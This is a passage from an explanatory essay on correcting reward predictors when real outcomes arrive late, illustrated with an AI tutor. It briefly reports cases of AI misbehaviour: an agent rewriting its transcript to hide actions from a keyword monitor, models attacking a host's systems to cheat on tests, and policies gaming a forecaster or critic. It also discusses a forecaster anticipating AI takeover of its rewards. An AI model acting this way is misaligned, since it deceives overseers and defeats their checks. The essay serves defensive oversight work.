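The policy also must not be able to edit the judge's evidence. In Ghosh's set-up, the agent worked in a container, an isolated environment on a host computer. After the container stopped, the host ran the tests on a copy of the agent's files in fresh containers. The host also kept a signed log of every action, outside the agent's reach. In a scripted demonstration, rewriting the agent's own transcript hid two actions from a simple keyword check, but they remained in the signed log. This shows that such tampering can work, though Sonnet 5.5 never altered its transcript in 40 trial runs.

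The university could do something similar by writing the exam after the last tutoring session, storing it on a separate system and supervising the students who take it. This would prevent an early leak of the questions, but the tutor could still influence people, for example by encouraging a student to bring hidden notes. Ghosh's agents also cheated without touching the tests, and a tutor could teach narrow tricks that work on a secure but predictable exam.

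When the outcome comes late, these barriers have to hold until the marks are final. A tutor that can't reach the exam system during training might gain access months later, when the university connects it to more software. Rogero describes AI agents that looked for other routes when developers blocked one. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests. So the fact that a barrier held during training may be little evidence that it will hold the following year.

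The people who control the records also have to remain in control. Arun considers a forecaster that expects AI systems to have taken over its rewards by the time a question resolves. This forecaster would have a reason to predict whatever those systems will reward, even if today's records are secure. Arun advises asking mainly about events that will resolve well before any takeover, or forecasting earlier warning signs, such as safeguards starting to fail.

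## Correcting the predictions as real outcomes arrive

Once the exam marks are final, the university can compare them with the forecasts that trained the tutor. It has to prepare for this before training starts, because nobody can check a forecast that nobody saved. The procedure has five steps:

1. Log every prediction that served as a reward, with the conversation, the date, and the versions of the tutor and the predictor.
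2. Choose a random sample of the sessions and find out how those students did in the exam.
3. Compare each prediction in the sample with the realized outcome.
4. Use the average error to correct the estimate for all the sessions.
5. Retrain the predictor on the new outcomes before training the tutor any further.

### Prediction-powered inference

The fourth step has a standard statistical form, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed from older methods for correcting surveys. With predictions for N cases and outcomes for n of them,

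corrected average = average prediction over all N − average of (prediction − outcome) over the n.

Suppose the tutor has taught 10,000 students, one session each, and the forecaster put their average chance of passing at 0.70. The university follows up a random sample of 200 students. The forecaster's average for them was 0.71, but their actual pass rate was 0.62. The forecasts for the sample were 0.09 too high on average, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 students is 0.70 − 0.09 = 0.61. This is slightly below the sample's pass rate because the forecaster rated the sampled students slightly above average.

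The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the errors/n + variance of the predictions/N).

If the standard deviation is 0.46 for the errors and 0.15 for the predictions, the margin of error is 0.064, so the true pass rate is probably between 0.55 and 0.67. The forecaster's estimate of 0.70 is outside that range. The formula assumes that the 200 sessions come from the same population as the rest and that the forecaster wasn't trained on their outcomes.

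The forecasts have helped very little here, since the 200 results alone would give a margin of 0.067. Even a good forecast leaves most of the variation in pass/fail results unexplained. Exam scores would work better. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the predictor's errors have one of 7, the forecasts reduce the margin from 2.1 points to 1.0. Without them, it would take more than 800 students to get a margin that small.

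Poor predictions can widen the margin of error. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by weighting the predictions by how well they track the outcomes, so useless predictions get a weight near zero. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) covers the case where the university has so few exam results that it needs the same ones to train the forecaster and to correct it. The method divides the results into groups, then checks each group's results against predictions from a forecaster trained on the other groups.

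A corrected average measures how well the tutor is doing, but it doesn't fix the reward, because subtracting 0.09 from every forecast leaves the ranking of replies unchanged. The university also has to find out which replies the forecaster overrates.

### Why the sample has to be random

Suppose the whole error comes from the misleading hints. They appear in 2,000 of the 10,000 sessions, where the forecaster predicts a 95% chance of passing but the real chance is 50%. For the other 8,000, it correctly predicts a chance of about 64%. The average error is again 9 points, but the corrected estimate now depends heavily on how the university picks the sessions.

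| Sessions followed up | Share with hints | Average overestimate | Corrected pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20% | 9 points | 61% |
| Students who answer an email, if those given hints are a third as likely to reply | 8% | 3.5 points | 66.5% |
| Sessions the tutor picks, all without hints | 0% | 0 points | 70% |
| Equal numbers with and without hints, unweighted | 50% | 22.5 points | 47.5% |

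More replies to the email would only shrink the margin of error around the wrong number. Letting the policy pick its own sample is worse, because training could reward it for picking sessions that make its forecasts look accurate. The same bias appears if the tutor writes several candidate replies and sends only the one with the highest forecast, because the unsent replies also received rewards but have no real outcomes.

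The university can correct the last row because it knows each session's chance of being chosen. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) uses the usual remedy of dividing each error by that chance. If the university follows up 5% of the sessions with hints and 1.25% of the others, it gets 100 of each. Each hint session counts 20 times and each of the others 80 times, which brings the average overestimate back to 9 points.

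*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) uses such weights so that follow-up can focus on cases where the model is uncertain, which can give the same precision with far fewer outcomes. This is risky when a policy has trained against the forecaster. The forecaster's confidence about the hints is 95%, so a rule based on its uncertainty would rarely check them. According to *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025), poor uncertainty scores can also make the estimates very noisy, partly because a case with a tiny chance of selection gets a very large weight. Giving every session a reasonable minimum chance of selection limits both problems.

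### Retraining on what the policy does now

A random sample measures the average error but can easily miss a new trick that is still rare. The university should therefore also check some of the sessions with the highest forecasts, as Ma and Zhao recommend, and keep those results out of the unweighted average.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, used targeted checks of this kind. Their policy proposed changes to the way small language models are built and trained. Testing every proposal in a typical run would have meant 25,600 experiments and more than a million GPU-hours, so another language model predicted each result from a list of past experiments, and the prediction served as the reward. They describe the danger with a simple identity:

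real value = predicted value + average prediction error under the current policy.

Training raises the first term on the right but gets no information about the second. Lin and colleagues therefore paused training at intervals, ran some of the current policy's highest-rated proposals, and added the measured results to the predictor's list. The predictor's rankings stayed mostly sound with these updates, but eventually became worse than chance when the list was fixed.

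On standard language models held out of training, the trained policy's proposals also brought a larger average improvement than those of GPT-6-sol, a much stronger model (17.1 against 6.5 thousandths of a bit per byte). But when GPT-6-sol could read 300 past results, the trained policy won only 51.7% of direct comparisons, so its average lead came from a few large gains.

Retraining has limits even when new labels are plentiful. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of collecting new preferences on the latest policy's replies, retraining the reward model, and training the policy again. The preferences came from a larger reward model instead of human raters. Keeping the data from all earlier rounds worked much better than using only the newest data. Most methods gained little after the third round, and a small amount of gaming remained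 after the fourth, which would take four years to reach with the tutor. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was safer than carrying it over, because carried-over policies often failed to recover from early gaming.

### Learning from partial outcomes

The university can start learning before the exam. Streaming services have a similar problem with new podcasts. A recommendation is valuable if the listener is still coming back two months later, but by then the podcast is no longer new. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Spotify now uses for this.

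The data record whether each listener played the show on each of the 60 days after discovering it, and the reward is the number of days they did. The method uses older shows to estimate how much shows differ and how closely listening on early days correlates with listening on later days. It then makes a forecast for each new show and updates it daily.

A version of the calculation with one early measurement shows how this works. Suppose past versions of the tutor averaged 60 points both on a test after three months and on the final exam. Across versions, each average had an SD of 5, and the two had a correlation of 0.8. Individual students' scores vary by 15 points. A new version's first 100 students average 66 on the early test. The update is

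new forecast = old forecast + [c/(v + s²/m)] × surprise,

where c is the covariance between the two averages (0.8 × 5 × 5 = 20), v is the variance of the early average across versions (25), s²/m is the noise from having only 100 students (225/100 = 2.25), and the surprise is 6 points. The forecast for the exam rises from 60 to 64.4, and its SD falls from 5 to 3.2. Spotify's model does the same with all the days at once.

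The method chooses shows by Thompson sampling. For each show, it draws a plausible value at random from the current forecast and recommends the show with the highest draw. A show with an uncertain forecast therefore still gets some listeners.

The first version of *Impatient Bandits* (2023) found that, in 8.77 million listening records, eight days of data accounted for half of the variation in shows' average rewards, and a month accounted for 95%. The researchers then simulated recommendations from 200 shows with three methods: one used partial outcomes, one waited 60 days for the full reward, and one used only whether listeners came back on the second day. The second-day method did about as well as partial outcomes for a month, then stopped improving because it had settled on the wrong shows. The method that waited had no reward data to guide its choices for the first 60 days. Compared with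 always picking the best show, partial outcomes lost less than half as much listening as either alternative when new shows kept replacing old ones.

Spotify also ran a two-month randomized test on its app. For recently released shows, each recommendation users saw led to over 50% more active days than under the existing system. Across all shows the gain was 7%, with slightly fewer new discoveries. The existing system gave every new show the same long-term score until 60-day data arrived, so the test compares using partial outcomes with waiting for full ones, not with using a good short-term proxy. The test also left out the deliberate exploration.

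A tutor would probably gain less from this method. A podcast's early days count towards its reward, but nothing that happens in a tutor's first months counts towards next year's exam, so the method would need the same assumptions as a surrogate index. It also depends on good records of similar cases. In the simulations, a model that started without data from older shows did about as badly as waiting for the full outcome.

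Early results can also mislead because people's interest in something new may wear off, or they may need time to benefit from it. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* addresses this problem for lasting product changes. In two experiments on the messaging app WeChat, each with over a million users, the researchers forecast later effects from the early weeks alone, then compared the forecasts with what happened. Their method reduced bias by an average of 59.8% compared with two simpler forecasts. The university could run the same check on last year's students by hiding all data after the third month.

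### Keeping up with the policy

A predictor checked under last year's policy has not been tested on this year's. Suppose the tutor used misleading hints in 20% of sessions last year, and further training has raised this to 50%. The average forecast is now 79%. Subtracting last year's 9-point error gives 70%, but the real pass rate is 57%.

The old outcomes are still useful if the university reweights them. It knows from last year that the forecaster overrates hints by 45 points, and it can count how often the tutor gives hints now, which gives the right correction of 22.5 points. This works only for kinds of reply that last year's tutor also gave, because the university has no outcomes to reweight for new kinds.

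The important quantity is therefore how much the policy changes before the results come back. If each update widens the gap between forecast and outcome by half a point, and the university will tolerate five points, it can make ten updates before it needs new results. That allows ten updates a year if the only results come from the exam, or ten a week if students take a closed-book test a week after each lesson. This is the latency in Christiano's account of low-stakes alignment. The estimate of ten updates is optimistic because the gap needn't grow steadily and could jump if a tutor finds a new trick in a single round.

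A sensible schedule would update the tutor using weekly tests and use the yearly exam results to check whether those tests still predict the exam. If a new group of students started every month, exam results would arrive monthly, but each set would still reflect a year-old version of the tutor. The university could also keep some students on an older version, so that it always has one version with a complete record.

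### Detecting a growing gap

In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a language model's reward went from 0.19 above its true accuracy to 0.70 above as it trained on the scores of a fixed critic, a model that estimates whether an answer is correct. The critic gave short answers higher scores, so the language model stopped reasoning and its answers became 73% shorter within 100 steps. Its accuracy on separate test questions fell by 17 points after 100 steps and 32 after 230.

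Plotting predicted and realized outcomes together would show a gap of that size, but smaller gaps are easy to confuse with noise. Testing for a gap every week at the usual 5% level gives a 93% chance of at least one false alarm over 52 weeks, if the tests are independent. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) ran a common version of this check on data in which nothing had changed, and it raised an alarm in 75% of cases.

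Sequential tests avoid this by using wider margins that hold at every look. The rule in Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, is to raise an alarm when

lower bound on the average loss so far > upper bound on the original loss + tolerance.

The chance of ever raising a false alarm then stays below a level chosen in advance, but detection is slow. In a test on a question-answering model, with one labelled and fifteen unlabelled cases per step, the true loss passed the limit at step 280 and the alarm came at about step 500, or about step 530 without the unlabelled cases. If the university followed up four students a week, collecting the 220 labelled results between steps 280 and 500 would take 55 weeks, on top of the year's wait for each exam.

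An alarm also doesn't identify the cause, since the predictor may have changed instead of the tutor. This can happen without notice if the predictor is another company's model. Li's remedy is to have the current predictor regularly rescore a fixed set of old cases with known labels. Because the cases stay the same, any shift in their scores must come from the predictor. This check detected a real, unannounced change of model version in all 60 runs. If the scores on the old cases hold steady while the gap on new ones grows, the tutor or its students have probably changed.

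Li also found that, at every sampling rate tested, monitoring only the overall average missed a decline confined to one topic. The university should therefore track each subject and type of student separately, and set a stricter threshold for each to limit false alarms.

The same approach can settle when to replace the forecaster. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) compares the old forecasts with a correction fixed in advance. The score starts at 1. After each new exam result, the university multiplies it by the probability that the corrected forecast gave to that result, divided by the probability that the old one gave. If the old forecast gives a 0.70 chance of passing and the corrected one gives 0.61, a pass multiplies the score by 0.87 and a fail by 1.3. The university can switch when the score reaches 20, because the chance of that happening is at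 most 5% if the old forecast is right. If the true pass rate is 0.61, reaching 20 takes about 160 students. A score of 20 shows that the correction is better than the old forecast, but the correction may still be wrong.

### When to pause training

The university should set its stopping rules before training, when it has no promising run to protect. It should pause if:

- the gap between forecasts and outcomes exceeds the tolerance in a sequential test;
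- forecasts keep rising while scores on the weekly closed-book test stay flat or fall;
- the tutor has used up its updates since the last results;
- a growing share of its replies are of a kind with no recorded outcomes.

The last two rules require a pause even when there is no sign of harm. They matter most when outcomes are late, because a tutor can change a lot before the first bad result arrives.

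Pausing training doesn't change the tutor that students are already using, so the university also has to restore the last version with good results. It should resume training from that version once it has retrained the forecaster.

Correcting the predictions doesn't help students who have already taken the exam. If all 40,000 students at Maryland used a version that lowered the pass rate by two percentage points, 800 more would fail before the university saw the first result. Some could resit, but others might lose a scholarship or leave. Releasing the version to 2,000 students first would reduce the extra failures to 40.

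Late correction suits mistakes that are small, frequent and reversible. Some harm is too serious to risk even in a small trial. The heart drugs that suppressed extra beats killed patients before the investigators could stop the trial, and correcting the forecast afterwards saved only future patients. A random sample will also usually miss rare disasters. If a mistake could be large, rare or irreversible, the developer has to block the action beforehand or require a person to approve it, however good the forecast looks.
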